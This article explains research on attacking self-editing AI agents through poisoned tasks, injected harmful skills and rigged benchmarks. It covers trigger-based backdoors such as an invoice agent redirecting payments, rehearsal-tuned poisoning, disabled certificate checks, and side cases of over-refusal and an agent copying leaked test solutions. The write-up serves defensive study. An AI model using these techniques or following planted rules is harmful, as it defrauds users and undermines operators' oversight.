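# How attackers can steer self-editing AI agents through poisoned tasks, malicious skills and crafted trajectories

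## How a self-editing agent changes itself and what an attacker can reach

An AI agent is a large language model connected to tools, such as a browser, a file system or a spreadsheet program, that let it carry out multi-step tasks. In most agents, the model's weights and instructions stay fixed after release, so whatever the agent works out during one task is lost afterward. A self-editing agent retains some of it, because its activity updates stored state (instructions, memories, settings, code or weights) that affects how it handles later tasks. Research papers usually call such agents "self-evolving" or "self-improving".

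An outsider who can influence the work an agent learns from may also influence the lessons it stores, and so affect how it behaves towards other users long afterwards. The extent of this influence depends on what the outsider controls and how those inputs are checked or processed before they reach the agent's stored state.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible edits into two groups. An agent can change its underlying model, which is slow but gives more stable learning, or it can change the scaffold around the model, which consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Scaffold edits are typically faster and easier to reverse. Much of the attack research of 2026 concerns one part of the scaffold, the skill. A skill is a reusable package of instructions, usually a text file and sometimes a few scripts, that the agent loads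 when a task matches it. The store of skills is called the skill library.

### The loop from task to edit

When a task arrives, such as a request to correct an invoice in a workbook, the solver, the part of the system that carries out tasks, loads the skills that seem to fit and works through the request with its tools. The system records the run as a trajectory, which contains the request, the reasoning, the tool calls and their results, and the final outcome. It then adds feedback, such as a test result or a user's correction. The evolver, a second part that is normally also a language model, reads a batch of trajectories, identifies what separated the successes from the failures, and proposes an update to the skills. A selection step accepts or rejects the proposal. If the update is accepted, the solver loads the new text on later tasks, and the evolver reads the trajectories of those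 tasks in the next round.

In compact form:

S′ = Evolve(S, B), with B = {τ₁, …, τₙ}

S is the set of skills before the update, and S′ is the set after it. B is the batch, and each τ is the trajectory of one task. Evolve covers both the evolver's proposal and the selection step. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of update batch after batch, so an agent that starts with skills S₀ has skills S_T after T batches. The paper calls the tasks in those batches evolution tasks. The solver runs each batch with the skills that earlier batches produced, so a bad early edit can affect the evidence for every later edit.

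*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, divides Evolve into several decisions. One mechanism turns the trajectory and feedback into a set of candidate updates. A selection policy then picks one or none of them, using an estimate of each update's usefulness and a condition that represents the safety and authorisation evidence it needs. A final operator commits, revises, ignores or quarantines the selected update.

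The survey uses the term "promotion" for the critical step, in which evidence from one episode takes on a more lasting, more general or more action-guiding role. For example, a trajectory, which records what happened in one task, can be turned into a skill, which tells the agent what to do in later tasks. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) places the security boundary of these systems at this step. The paper contrasts attacks on promotion with attacks on retrieval, where a planted document goes straight into the context of a single answer. In an attack on promotion, the evolver must first accept the planted material as a reusable lesson and write it into a skill, and the harm occurs only when a later task uses that skill.

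### Two forerunners and four current systems

Early versions of this idea appeared in 2023. *Reflexion* (2023) turned a bare success or failure signal into a short written reflection and added it to the agent's context for the next attempt. This raised performance on AlfWorld, a set of decision-making tasks, by 22 percentage points over twelve rounds. *Voyager* (2023) stored what its agent learned in a more lasting form. The agent played Minecraft and saved working programs to a growing skill library, which it could then use on new tasks in a fresh world.

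Four later systems appear repeatedly in the attack literature. They differ mainly in whose trajectories they learn from and how they decide what to keep.

*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) edits one skill document much as a model is trained. A separate optimizer model reads scored runs and proposes a limited number of additions, deletions and replacements. The system keeps the edited document only if it scores higher than the previous version on a held-out set of tasks. With a skill of at most a couple of thousand tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 improved from 41.8 to 80.7 on SpreadsheetBench, a test of spreadsheet work.

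*Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assigns successes and failures to different analyst agents. Each analyst proposes a patch from a single trajectory, and a series of merges combines the patches into one skill directory. The merging model has instructions to prefer patterns that recur across independent patches and to drop one-off edits. This is sensible protection against noise, but it is weaker against an attacker who can make a malicious pattern recur across patches.

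*SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pools the sessions of many users and groups them by the skill they used. An evolver then refines that skill, creates a new one or skips the group. Overnight, the system runs the old and new versions on tasks from the day, keeps the better one and copies it to every user's agent. The trial ran for six days with eight simultaneous users. Accounts of the overnight check differ. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) classes the released software as "ungated", while Chen, Jiang and colleagues describe the session-quality judge and the check before publication as options that an operator can enable. Whether a particular installation has a working gate, meaning a check that an edit must pass before it takes effect, therefore depends on its configuration.

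Hermes Agent is a personal assistant that people run on their own machines or servers. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* page advertises "a built-in learning loop" in which the agent creates skills from experience and improves them during use. According to Nous Research's *Skills System* documentation, the agent can write, patch and delete its own skills, and so can a background review that runs after a turn. A setting that holds all these changes for human approval is off by default.

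For skills that an agent writes from experience, most of the automatic checks in these designs measure usefulness, recurrence or format. Nous Research also documents a separate setting for Hermes Agent that scans the text of such skills for dangerous patterns. None of these checks establishes who supplied the evidence, as Chen, Jiang and colleagues say explicitly of SkillClaw's optional modules. Chen, Feng and colleagues state the general principle that a locally successful update has evidence of usefulness but no permission for broader reuse. Ma and colleagues' argument that deployed skills cannot degrade, because only improvements get through, holds only for the qualities that the overnight comparison measures. If that comparison uses only ordinary tasks, a planted rule that doesn't affect them may pass.

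### What an attacker wants, knows, controls and can afford

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. Attack results mean little without one, because a method may work only for an attacker who can read the skill library.

Many attacks on skills aim to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen cue, the trigger, is present. *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (Luo, Wang and Shu, 2026) describes an agent that completes the task as usual but adds the attacker's action when the trigger is present. The rest of the time, the agent behaves exactly as it would after a round of learning without an attack. In the paper's example, an agent that manages an organisation's invoices makes the edit a user asked for and, if the request contains a certain phrase, also swaps the payment account for the attacker's.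 Because the requested edit succeeds, nobody has reason to check until the money is gone. Lin and colleagues distinguish this added behaviour from a second goal, making the agent's answers wrong whenever the trigger appears. They expect wrong answers to be harder to plant because the learning process rewards whatever solves tasks.

A backdoor also needs someone to activate it. Either the attacker can place the trigger in a later task, as Lin and colleagues assume, or the trigger must be wording that other users will use on their own.

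All three studies describe a weak attacker, but they differ on what attackers know, what they can access and how much they can inject. Luo and colleagues give the attacker only an ordinary user's access, which means submitting requests and seeing the responses but not reading the skills or the trajectories. In Lin and colleagues' study, the attacker cannot see those either, but knows how the learning mechanism works, has a copy of the evolution tasks, and can rehearse on a stand-in agent before injecting up to a fixed number of poisoned tasks. This attacker writes both the instruction and the reference answer for each poisoned task, and so also influences the feedback. Chen, Jiang and colleagues assume an attacker who can read the public or installed skill and contribute finished trajectories, by default three in a batch of thirty, but who cannot see the other records, the filters or the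 evolver's prompt.

Five kinds of access cover these cases and the others in the literature.

| Access | What the attacker controls | Where it enters the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting tasks | The wording of requests, sometimes with a reference answer | Before the solver starts; the solver produces the trajectory itself |
| Contributing trajectories | Whole records of past work | Between solver and evolver, as part of the batch B |
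| Publishing skills | A finished skill on a public hub, repository or website | Directly in the skill library S, once somebody installs it |
| Controlling pages or files the agent reads | Web pages, emails, documents, tool results | During the solver's work, as observations inside a trajectory |
| Controlling the benchmark or score | Test cases, reference answers or the grader | At the feedback and selection steps |

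The rows differ in how many of the system's own steps lie between the attacker and the stored state. An attacker who submits tasks must get the solver to perform the unwanted behaviour and then get the evolver to generalise from it. One who contributes trajectories can skip the first step. One who publishes skills skips both, but must persuade a person or an agent to install the package and get it past any scan the platform runs. An attacker who controls the score can instead make a harmful edit look like an improvement. This matters most for agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code and tests the result on benchmarks.

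In real systems the rows of the table overlap, and one assistant can be open to several at once. *Practice Makes Unsafe* explains that SkillClaw normally records sessions through a local proxy in front of the model. A dishonest user who controls the machine running the proxy could presumably alter the record as well as the request. Hermes Agent has a command that lets the user turn a web page or a folder of documents into a skill, so an attacker who controls the page comes close to controlling the skill. Hermes Agent also installs skills from public hubs and arbitrary web addresses, after a security scan.

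An attack can spread as far as the system shares its skills. If the system pools experience across users, as SkillClaw does, one participant's trajectories can change everybody's skills, and the attacker needs only an account. If an agent learns from a single user, Luo and colleagues note that the attacker needs temporary use of that user's account to supply trajectories, for instance through a hijacked session. Attackers can use planted pages and published skills against either design.

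### Why a stored edit is a different problem

In indirect prompt injection, which security researchers have studied for several years, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. If the instructions aren't saved, their influence ends with the session. The damage may last longer, as Chen, Feng and colleagues point out, because a single tool call can send money or delete files. But to repeat the attack, the attacker has to reach the agent again.

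Once an attacker's instruction is stored in a skill, it acts on each task that loads it, for any user who shares the library, without further action by the attacker. The solver also receives it as the agent's own procedure, whereas the same sentence on a web page would be outside text competing with the user's request. The page or request that introduced the instruction may no longer exist by the time anyone notices the harm.

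An agent also derives summaries, rules and further skills from its stored state. Chen, Feng and colleagues cite SkillJack, an attack that plants behaviour by having the agent extract skills from poisoned records. Its developers reported that 80.0% of the attacks carried by skills persisted after the original records were deleted. Cleaning up therefore requires tracing a stored item's lineage, meaning everything later derived from it, and few evaluations do this. The survey found plenty of work on how malicious material gets in, when it activates and how to block it locally, but little evidence on repairing what the agent derived from it or on what happens once the agent resumes learning. Recovery is also harder to demonstrate than an attack, because it has to be shown for every place where the influence could become active again, not just for one working path.

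None of this requires malicious text at the start. Chen, Feng and colleagues take the sentence "for this user, choose the fastest option even if it costs more" and move it from one store to the next. On a web page it is an unverified claim. In long-term memory it becomes a preference, in a skill a decision rule, and in a workflow policy a way of routing many later tasks. In a tool-call template it can affect purchases and bookings. The wording stays the same, but its authority (what it may cause the agent to do) and its scope (the tasks and people it applies to) grow. Ordinary summarising can have the same effect. Three notes saying that a user wants short answers on one project become a standing preference for all projects if the summary leaves out the project's name.

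A filter that looks for harmful content will miss such cases, because the content was harmless when it came in. The survey proposes treating permission to store something and permission to act on it as separate grants, and checking the second at the moment of use. It also proposes four conditions for promoting a lesson to a new role, none of which is met by success on the original task: the new role must be authorised, the original limits must still hold in the new setting, the evidence against the lesson must have been kept, and the descendant must still be traceable to its source.

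To describe a change of this sort from start to finish, Chen, Feng and colleagues offer a framework called SAVER. The letters stand for five fields:

- Substrate: where the influence is stored, for example a memory entry, a skill or a model adapter.
- Adaptation: the operation that changed it. The survey counts seven, namely add, abstract, activate, modify, forget, propagate and migrate.
- Violation: the safety property that the operation failed to preserve, such as provenance (the record of who and what an item came from), privacy or a limit on authority.
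- Exposure: the place where the failure becomes visible, such as a tool call or a shared file.
- Response: the measure that could contain, repair or revoke the influence.

In the invoice example, the substrate is the spreadsheet skill. The adaptation is a migration from a record of past work into a standing procedure. The violation is a loss of provenance and a gain in authority, because one user's request now governs how the agent handles other people's payments. Exposure comes with the altered account number, and an adequate response would have to remove the rule from the skill and from anything derived from it.

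The survey presents SAVER only as a vocabulary for analysis. A system without such records may still be safe, and even in a system that keeps them, summarising and abstraction can partly erase the lineage needed for a repair.

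## Poisoned tasks that teach the agent a hidden rule

An attacker who can only submit tasks has to word them so that the evolver learns a hidden rule from the solver's accurate record of its own work.

Two attacks published in 2026 use poisoned tasks to teach an agent a hidden rule. The Trajectory Backdoor Attack (TBA), by Luo and colleagues, uses one fixed design against every system. BadEvolve, by Lin and colleagues, tests its tasks on a copy of the target system and revises them until they work. A third project, SARGE, lets the attacker write part of the agent's side of the conversation as well.

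### The invoice attack, step by step

Suppose several employees share an agent that maintains their organisation's invoice workbook. An attacker with a normal account picks a phrase that could pass for accounting jargon, then sends the agent a series of real editing jobs, about half of which contain the phrase.

The requests with the phrase also include a few example records, which together imply that a job containing the phrase is complete only if the payment account changes too. The solver makes the edit, changes the account and finishes the task. The remaining requests have neither the phrase nor the examples, and the solver handles them normally.

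The evolver reads the batch. Across many different invoices, an extra step appears every time the phrase does, and only then, so the evolver writes the step into the spreadsheet skill as part of the procedure. Later, a colleague asks for a routine correction to an invoice that contains the phrase. The request includes none of the attacker's examples, but the solver loads the skill, corrects the invoice and redirects the payment.

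Both the solver and the evolver work as designed throughout. The attacker may not know whether the plan worked until someone uses the phrase.

### Three obstacles and how TBA gets past them

Luo and colleagues identify three points at which such an attack can fail.

The attacker first has to get the behaviour to occur. A solver following a clean skill has no reason to change a payment account when its task is to correct a date. The attacker could ask for the change, but the resulting record wouldn't show when to leave the account alone. TBA's example records therefore cover all four combinations of the phrase and the extra action being present or absent, and mark each one as accepted or rejected.

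The evolver must also be able to recover the condition from the trajectory. A trajectory can be long, and its summary may keep the action but omit the condition that called for it. TBA's requests have the solver state the rule it has inferred before applying it, so the trajectory contains both the rule and an example of its use.

Finally, the evolver has to keep the rule. Evolvers favour recurring patterns, so TBA repeats the rule across varied tasks and mixes in clean tasks, which makes the rule look like a general feature of the work.

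The first obstacle can stop an attack outright. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) shows this with a different kind of learner, SED, a defence that writes security rules after observing attacks. Noor and Jiang hid an instruction in content that the protected agent would read. An agent running on a Nemotron model followed it, and from that one episode SED learned a rule so broad that the agent later completed only 18 of 50 legitimate requests, compared with all 50 in the control runs. Agents running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 ignored the instruction, so they produced no harmful trajectory and SED learned nothing.

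That resistance may not help much against poisoned tasks. A model can learn to distrust instructions on a web page, but it has to follow its user's instructions to be useful, and in TBA the attacker is the user.

### How well TBA worked

Luo and colleagues tested TBA on SkillOpt and Trace2Skill with three benchmarks: SearchQA (answering questions from search snippets), OfficeQA (finding and calculating figures in documents) and SpreadsheetBench. Each run used one batch of 40 trajectories, from two triggered and two clean versions of each of ten base tasks. The agent then received 40 new tasks, half of them with the trigger and none with the teaching material. As a harmless stand-in for an attack, the planted action was to add a line with a task-specific code to the answer or write the code into a spreadsheet cell. Nobody tested the account swap itself, and a model might refuse to follow a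 more obviously harmful rule.

A triggered task counted as a success for the attacker only if the agent performed the exact action and got the original job right. The attack success rate, averaged over the three benchmarks, ranged from 45.6% to 70.6% across the eight combinations of model and evolution system. The rate for GPT-5.5 was about 70% on both systems. For Kimi-K2.5 it was 66.7% on SkillOpt and 60.6% on Trace2Skill, while for GPT-5.4 it was 70.6% on SkillOpt and 46.7% on Trace2Skill. Qwen3-VL-235B, the default model for the other comparisons, had the lowest average on SkillOpt.

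These rates understate how reliably the agent followed the hidden rule, because they count tasks it failed to solve as failed attacks. With Qwen on SkillOpt, the agent solved 50.0% of the triggered tasks and got both the task and the planted action right on 45.6%, so it performed the action correctly on about 91% of the tasks it solved. On Trace2Skill the share was 98%. Most of the gap between Qwen and GPT-5.5 on SkillOpt arose because GPT-5.5 solved more of the tasks.

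Simpler attacks did worse, though not always by much. The table gives average attack success with Qwen.

| What the attacker's tasks contained | SkillOpt | Trace2Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Clean tasks only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The trigger and the action, with no rule stated | 6.1% | 18.3% |
| The rule, stated outright | 20.6% | 46.7% |
| TBA | 45.6% | 51.1% |

On Trace2Skill, an attacker who just stated the rule did almost as well as one who used the full design. The comparison with the second row isn't perfectly even, because that attack ran for two learning passes on both systems, while TBA had four on SkillOpt and one on Trace2Skill. To estimate an upper limit, Luo and colleagues also wrote the rule directly into a clean skill, as an attacker with write access could, which gave 51.7%. TBA came within 6.1 points of that on SkillOpt and within 0.6 on Trace2Skill.

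In further tests on SkillOpt, five triggered trajectories out of 40 were enough for the attack to succeed 39.4% of the time. The success rate peaked at 51.7% with 20 triggered trajectories and fell to 37.8% when all 40 were triggered, probably because the evolver then had no examples of the solver withholding the action. Up to five later updates on clean tasks didn't remove the rule, and the success rate stayed between 42.2% and 46.7%. Removing any one of TBA's three components lowered the success rate from about 50% to between 32% and 38%.

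After poisoned learning, accuracy on clean tasks was 3.3 points lower than after clean learning on SkillOpt and 5.0 points lower on Trace2Skill. These differences amount to six and nine tasks out of 180 and could be due to chance, so an operator watching accuracy would see little evidence of the poisoning.

However, anyone who read one of TBA's requests would see the example records and the demand to state a rule. Luo and colleagues' defence tests covered a scanner for the finished skills and models tuned for safety classification, but no filter on incoming requests. The safety-tuned models did not protect reliably. The 20-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's open model lowered attack success from 53.9% to 43.3%, but the 120-billion-parameter version raised it from 47.8% to 51.7%.

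### BadEvolve and its four stages

Lin and colleagues ran TBA against four evolution systems: Trace2Skill, SkillOpt, SkillGrad and A-Evolve. Its success rate ranged from 0% to 97.3%. SkillGrad diagnoses errors in a batch and patches a single skill, accepting every patch. A-Evolve keeps several skills, which the solver loads from a catalogue as needed.

BadEvolve tries to tailor the poisoned tasks to the system. The attacker adds the same instruction to 20 evolution tasks, lets a stand-in agent learn from these and the clean tasks, and then tests the agent on validation tasks that contain the trigger. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, uses the results to revise the instruction, and the cycle repeats five times. Lin and colleagues evaluated each version of the instruction with five complete learning runs, so one attack took about 30 runs.

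Lin and colleagues built a version, TextGrad-Poison, that revises the instruction using only its final success rate. It worked badly, often "fixing" the wrong thing, because failures at quite different points all produce the same score of zero. BadEvolve instead separates four stages.

| Stage | What has to happen | A failure that Lin and colleagues observed |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | The evolver writes the rule into a skill | SkillGrad's evolver recorded lessons about wrong answers and left the rule out |
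| Activation | The solver loads that skill on a task with the trigger | A-Evolve stored the rule, but the solver loaded no skill |
| Following | The solver does what the rule says | With Trace2Skill, the solver loaded the rule and gave only its normal answer |
| Effect | The attacker's intended outcome results | No published case |

A trial succeeds only if it passes all four, so the attack success rate is a product of conditional probabilities:

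P(success) = P(I) × P(A | I) × P(F | A) × P(E | F)

Each factor is the share of trials that pass a stage among those that passed every earlier one.

One rehearsal, against SkillOpt on a set of questions about Wikipedia tables (WikiTQ), shows how this helps. At first, the rule reached the skill in two of five learning runs. Whenever it did, the solver loaded and followed it. If we take Effect as 1, the product is 0.4 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0.40, which matches the 40% that Lin and colleagues measured. Only Induction had room to improve. The evolver's logs showed that the step that ranks proposed edits had dropped the rule because it did not improve answer accuracy. Two revisions changed nothing, but the third brought the rule into four of five runs. The product became 0.8 × 1 × 0.99 × 1 ≈ 0.79, against a measured 79.5%.

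Improving one stage can also harm another, because a change to the instruction affects all of them. In a TextGrad-Poison run against A-Evolve, one revision raised Induction, the rate at which the rule ended up in the library, from 40% to 80%, but reduced Activation to zero, so the attack never worked. BadEvolve discards such a revision, returns to the previous version and records what failed.

Because the four factors multiply, an operator who can hold any one of them near zero defeats the attack, which is one reason to place gates at more than one point in the loop.

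### What BadEvolve achieved

The main test covered four evolution systems and three benchmarks (SpreadsheetBench, WikiTQ and OfficeQA), with Kimi-K2.5 as the victim's model. The attack aimed to make the agent perform an added action alongside its normal work (payload injection). Lin and colleagues report that BadEvolve's attack success rate averaged 79.6% and ranged from 59.3% to 100%, while TBA averaged 37.6% and TextGrad-Poison 27.8%. Clean accuracy was 1.1 points lower than for an agent that had learned only from clean tasks, though the loss was 5.9 points for SkillGrad on SpreadsheetBench.

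Each of the twelve results is an average of three learning runs, and many are close to 33%, 67% or 100%. This suggests that in any one run the agent tends to learn the rule completely or not at all. A result of 67% would then mean that an attacker has about a two in three chance of planting a rule that nearly always works, which is worse for the victim than a rule that works two times in three.

TBA's 37.6% is well below the 60.6% and 66.7% that Luo and colleagues measured with the same model, even though Lin and colleagues defined success more generously, counting the planted action even when the agent got the task wrong. But Lin and colleagues mixed 20 poisoned tasks with 40 or 50 clean ones, whereas half of Luo and colleagues' batch contained the trigger. The benchmarks and systems also differed, and the two teams cite different papers for SkillOpt, so they may have tested different software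 under that name. On SpreadsheetBench, TBA's rate fell from 65.0% to 27.0% with Trace2Skill and rose from 51.7% to 97.3% with SkillOpt. Rates like these depend on the whole set-up, so they are weak evidence of how effective an attack is on its own.

Answer corruption, which aims to make the agent get triggered tasks wrong, was harder to achieve, as Lin and colleagues had expected. They measured the share of questions that the agent answered correctly without the trigger but incorrectly with it. On WikiTQ with A-Evolve, BadEvolve reached 80.0% for Kimi-K2.5 and 54.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 68.5% and 18.0% for the better of the two rival attacks. On Trace2Skill, BadEvolve reached only 34.0%.

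The attack works because the solver scores well against the attacker's reference answers when it follows the corrupt rule on the poisoned tasks. In one test, the agent correctly added 11 and 13 to get 24, then reported 25. In that learning run, the trigger caused wrong answers on 80 of the 87 questions that the agent otherwise got right. Accuracy without the trigger stayed within 0.2 points of normal on A-Evolve.

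The attacker doesn't need to know which model the victim uses. Lin and colleagues attacked a victim running Kimi-K2.5 after rehearsing on GPT-OSS-120B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B, using SkillOpt and Trace2Skill on two benchmarks. Payload injection succeeded in 84.6% of trials on average, ranging from 59.7% to 100%. Rehearsing on Kimi-K2.5 itself gave an average of 81.9% over the same four settings. The rehearsal and the attack always used the same evolution system.

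### SARGE: asking the agent to keep a harmful skill

*EvoSkill Injection* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a cruder attack, which aims to make the agent store an openly harmful skill, such as help with cybercrime, with no hidden trigger. The attacker supplies a three-part conversation: a harmful request, a reply in which the assistant appears to comply, and a final message that praises the reply and tells the agent to save the behaviour.

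The attacker also writes the assistant's part of the conversation, so this attack requires more than the ability to submit tasks. A system that records only its own solver's output would not accept the conversation unchanged. SARGE falls between TBA and the attacks that insert finished trajectories, such as the one by Chen, Jiang and colleagues.

The conversations form a benchmark called EvoSkillBench, with 800 items in eight categories of harm. SARGE is a set of cooperating model agents that feed a conversation to the target, open a fresh session to check whether the skill persists, and rewrite the conversation if it doesn't. They get four attempts. An attack succeeds only if the target retrieves a stored skill and gives a harmful reply that reflects that specific skill.

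The basic attack succeeded against AutoSkill, a system that extracts skills from dialogue, in 18.8% of cases on the first attempt and 51.6% within four attempts. AutoSkill was running on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model. A longer attack, which also makes the skill more extreme and then praises its use, had success rates of 43.5% for planting a skill, 54.6% for escalating it and 49.9% for reinforcing it. With GPT-5.4 as both attacker and target, these rates ranged from 19.9% to 25.6%. The attacking model made a large difference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stored a harmful skill in less than 13% of cases when GPT-4o-mini wrote the attacks, but in 79.4% when DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote them.

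A stored skill does damage only if it affects later replies. To measure this, Kim and colleagues built EvoSkillSafetyBench, a set of 800 innocent-sounding follow-up requests that resemble the stored skills. After the attack, harmful replies rose from 6.5% to 19.2% on AutoSkill, from 5.5% to 32.5% on Voyager and from 8.8% to 15.2% on ExpeL, an agent that stores lessons from past successes and failures. ExpeL also refused about half of the requests, up from 16.2%. The requests were chosen because they overlap closely with a planted skill, so the effect on everyday use would be smaller.

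An attacker who only wants a harmful answer has an easier option in PAIR, an established jailbreak method that produced harmful replies to 33.6% of the same requests on AutoSkill.

Kim and colleagues then tried adding two defensive instructions to the agent's system prompt. The first was to treat retrieved skills as untrusted and check them before use. The second was to ignore any skill that conflicted with safety policy or with what the user wanted. Together they reduced harmful replies to 8.4% on AutoSkill and 5.2% on Voyager, about the level of an unattacked agent. But Voyager then refused 62.9% of the requests, compared with 19.2% before any attack.

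The malicious skills also stayed in the library. The instructions take effect when the agent composes a reply, after the system has extracted and saved the skill, and the defence doesn't delete saved skills. If the operator later removed the instructions, or shared the library with an agent that lacked them, the skills would presumably work again.

### Where real systems meet these assumptions

All of these attacks need the attacker's tasks to reach the evolver. Judging by SkillClaw's published design, they would, because it learns from every user's sessions and needs no human input beyond ordinary use, which Ma and colleagues present as an advantage. Hermes Agent normally learns from its owner, but Nous Research lists more than 15 platforms on which it can run, including email, Slack and Telegram. If the owner lets colleagues or customers message it there, they can submit tasks too. Luo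 and colleagues name both systems as exposed, but neither they nor Lin and colleagues tested either one.

The attacker's share of the evidence is harder to judge. Poisoned tasks made up about 30% of the total in BadEvolve's main test and half of the batch in TBA's. The smallest share for which Luo and colleagues give a figure is an eighth. SkillClaw's trial had eight simultaneous users, so a single dishonest account could have supplied that much. In a service with thousands of users that learned from all sessions together, one account would supply almost none of the evidence. But SkillClaw groups sessions by skill, so an attacker might still supply most of the evidence for a skill that few others need. TBA's test also differs from real use because the clean tasks in its batch were variants of the same ten base tasks, not the unrelated work of other people.

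BadEvolve makes the more demanding assumptions. Lin and colleagues justify giving the attacker a copy of the evolution tasks by noting that many evolution systems are open source and that tasks may come from public sources or user submissions. This argument holds for a company that tunes its agent on a public task collection before release, a practice that also exposes agents that rewrite their own code. It is weaker for an assistant that learns from private requests as they arrive, because an attacker could obtain the software but not other users' tasks, and would have to rehearse on guesses about them. Lin and colleagues did not test that case, nor did they test rehearsing on one evolution system and attacking another. TBA varies widely between systems, which suggests that switching systems would make the attack much less effective.

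Control over reference answers is even rarer outside a benchmark, because everyday requests don't come with them. SkillClaw takes its feedback from tool results, errors and the user's responses. A dishonest user could praise a wrong answer, but it is an open question whether this is enough to plant answer corruption. SkillClaw's overnight comparison gives attackers a different opening because it reuses the day's tasks, so the system could judge a poisoned edit on the same requests that produced it.

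The trigger is probably the easiest condition to meet. In the spreadsheet tests, it was a worksheet with a particular name, and in Lin and colleagues' other tests, it was a reference number in a table caption or document header. A file can include any of these, so an attacker who has planted a rule in an invoice agent would only have to send the organisation an invoice containing the trigger.

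## Poisoned benchmarks and scores for agents that rewrite their own code

In Lin and colleagues' BadEvolve, the attacker writes both the tasks and their reference answers. An ordinary user can rarely do this, but the publisher of a benchmark always does. A benchmark is a set of tasks with automatic tests, and some coding agents use one to decide which changes to their own code to build on. Whoever controls that benchmark controls both the experience the agent learns from and the score that guides its development.

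### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system, the DGM, begins with one simple coding agent, which consists of a language model with fixed weights, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. From there it builds an archive of agents, repeating five steps:

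1. Parent selection: the DGM draws an agent from the archive. High scores raise an agent's chances and a large number of working children lowers them, but no agent's chance falls to zero.
2. Diagnosis: a model reads the logs of the parent's benchmark run and proposes one improvement.
3. Self-modification: the parent receives the proposal as a coding task and carries it out on its own code, which produces a child.
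4. Re-testing: the child attempts ten benchmark tasks, then larger sets if it does well enough.
5. Retention: the child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

An agent can stay in the archive even if it doesn't outscore its parent. Its score affects how often it produces new agents. In one run, the best agent had two ancestors that scored below their own parents. A flawed agent can therefore remain available as a parent long after better ones have appeared.

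Over 80 rounds, the DGM's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test of repairs to real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. These 2025 scores are out of date because they came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, which newer models have since surpassed. The design is still in use, as is its central assumption that an agent with a higher benchmark score is a better programmer and therefore better at modifying itself. Zhang and colleagues themselves warned that changes made purely to raise the score might introduce vulnerabilities.

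### A benchmark that only insecure code can pass

Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, try to cause this deliberately. Their attacker controls the benchmark and its scoring but can't tamper with the agent, its model or the surrounding program. The attacker might publish a new benchmark or circulate an altered copy of a known one. The attacker wants later versions of the agent to write insecure code on ordinary tasks unrelated to the benchmark.

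The main benchmark, CertCheck, has five tasks that involve fetching data over HTTPS. Programs normally check the server's certificate to confirm that they have reached the real site. Without this check, someone on the network can impersonate the site and read or alter the traffic. In the poisoned version of CertCheck, every test server has a self-signed certificate, which no recognised authority has vouched for. Secure code can't connect to these servers, so the agent can pass only by turning the check off. Programmers sometimes have good reason to do that on internal servers, and the tests never directly reward the insecure setting.

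In the DGM, the attack has to get through every step of the loop. The agent turns the check off in some solutions, which appear in its logs. The diagnosis step reads the logs and proposes a tool that generates this recurring code. The parent builds the tool, and the child that has it scores higher and so gets more children. When somebody later gives one of these descendants an unrelated job, the descendant calls the tool and pastes the insecure code into its answer.

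Roesner and Kohno tested five kinds of flaw on two models before running any full evolution. For three of the five, at most 2 of 40 proposals from the diagnosis step were for a tool containing the flaw. When the flaw was code that evaluated untrusted input, for instance, the step proposed a safe version instead. Only the certificate flaw and a planted backdoor reached the finished tools often enough to justify a full run.

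CertCheck also failed against the original DGM. Its diagnosis prompt includes instructions that call for general improvements to the agent's abilities and discourage fixes for particular tasks, so DGM never proposed the kind of tool the attack needs. Roesner and Kohno removed those instructions and added encouragement to build reusable code generators. Their DGM results therefore describe an altered system, which an attacker could not create under their threat model.

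### Results in three systems

The other two systems did not need this change. SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, always builds on its best-scoring version and mostly edits its own instructions. Three model reviewers examine each proposal first. Hyperagents, a successor to the DGM, has a "meta agent" that rewrites the instructions of a "task agent". Roesner and Kohno fixed one unrelated fault in it, which had exposed the hidden tests and reference solutions in the project's version history. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found them and copied the insecure solution.

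After each evolution, the agent solved ten neutral tasks three times each. The servers in these tasks had valid certificates, so the agent had no reason to turn off the certificate check.

| System and model | Poisoned evolutions | What the agent developed | Insecure solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered DGM, gpt-oss-120b | 2 | One tool that was insecure by default and one that was not; the agent used neither | 0 of 30 in each |
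| Altered DGM, Qwen3.5-397B | 2 | A tool that always turns the check off | 30 of 30 in each |
| Altered DGM, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | Tools that were safe by default | 0 of 30 in each |
| SICA, Qwen3.5-397B | 2 | A standing instruction to turn the check off | 30 of 30 in each |
| SICA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | The same | 30 of 30 |
| Hyperagents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | The same | 30 of 30 in each |

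All eight evolutions on the clean version of CertCheck, with trusted certificates, led to agents that wrote secure code every time.

The thirty solutions in each cell come from a single evolved agent, so only the eleven poisoned evolutions count as independent evidence. Seven ended with complete contamination and four ended with none, an all-or-nothing pattern similar to BadEvolve's. Some of the evolved instructions told the agent to turn the check off "when needed", but the agents applied them everywhere.

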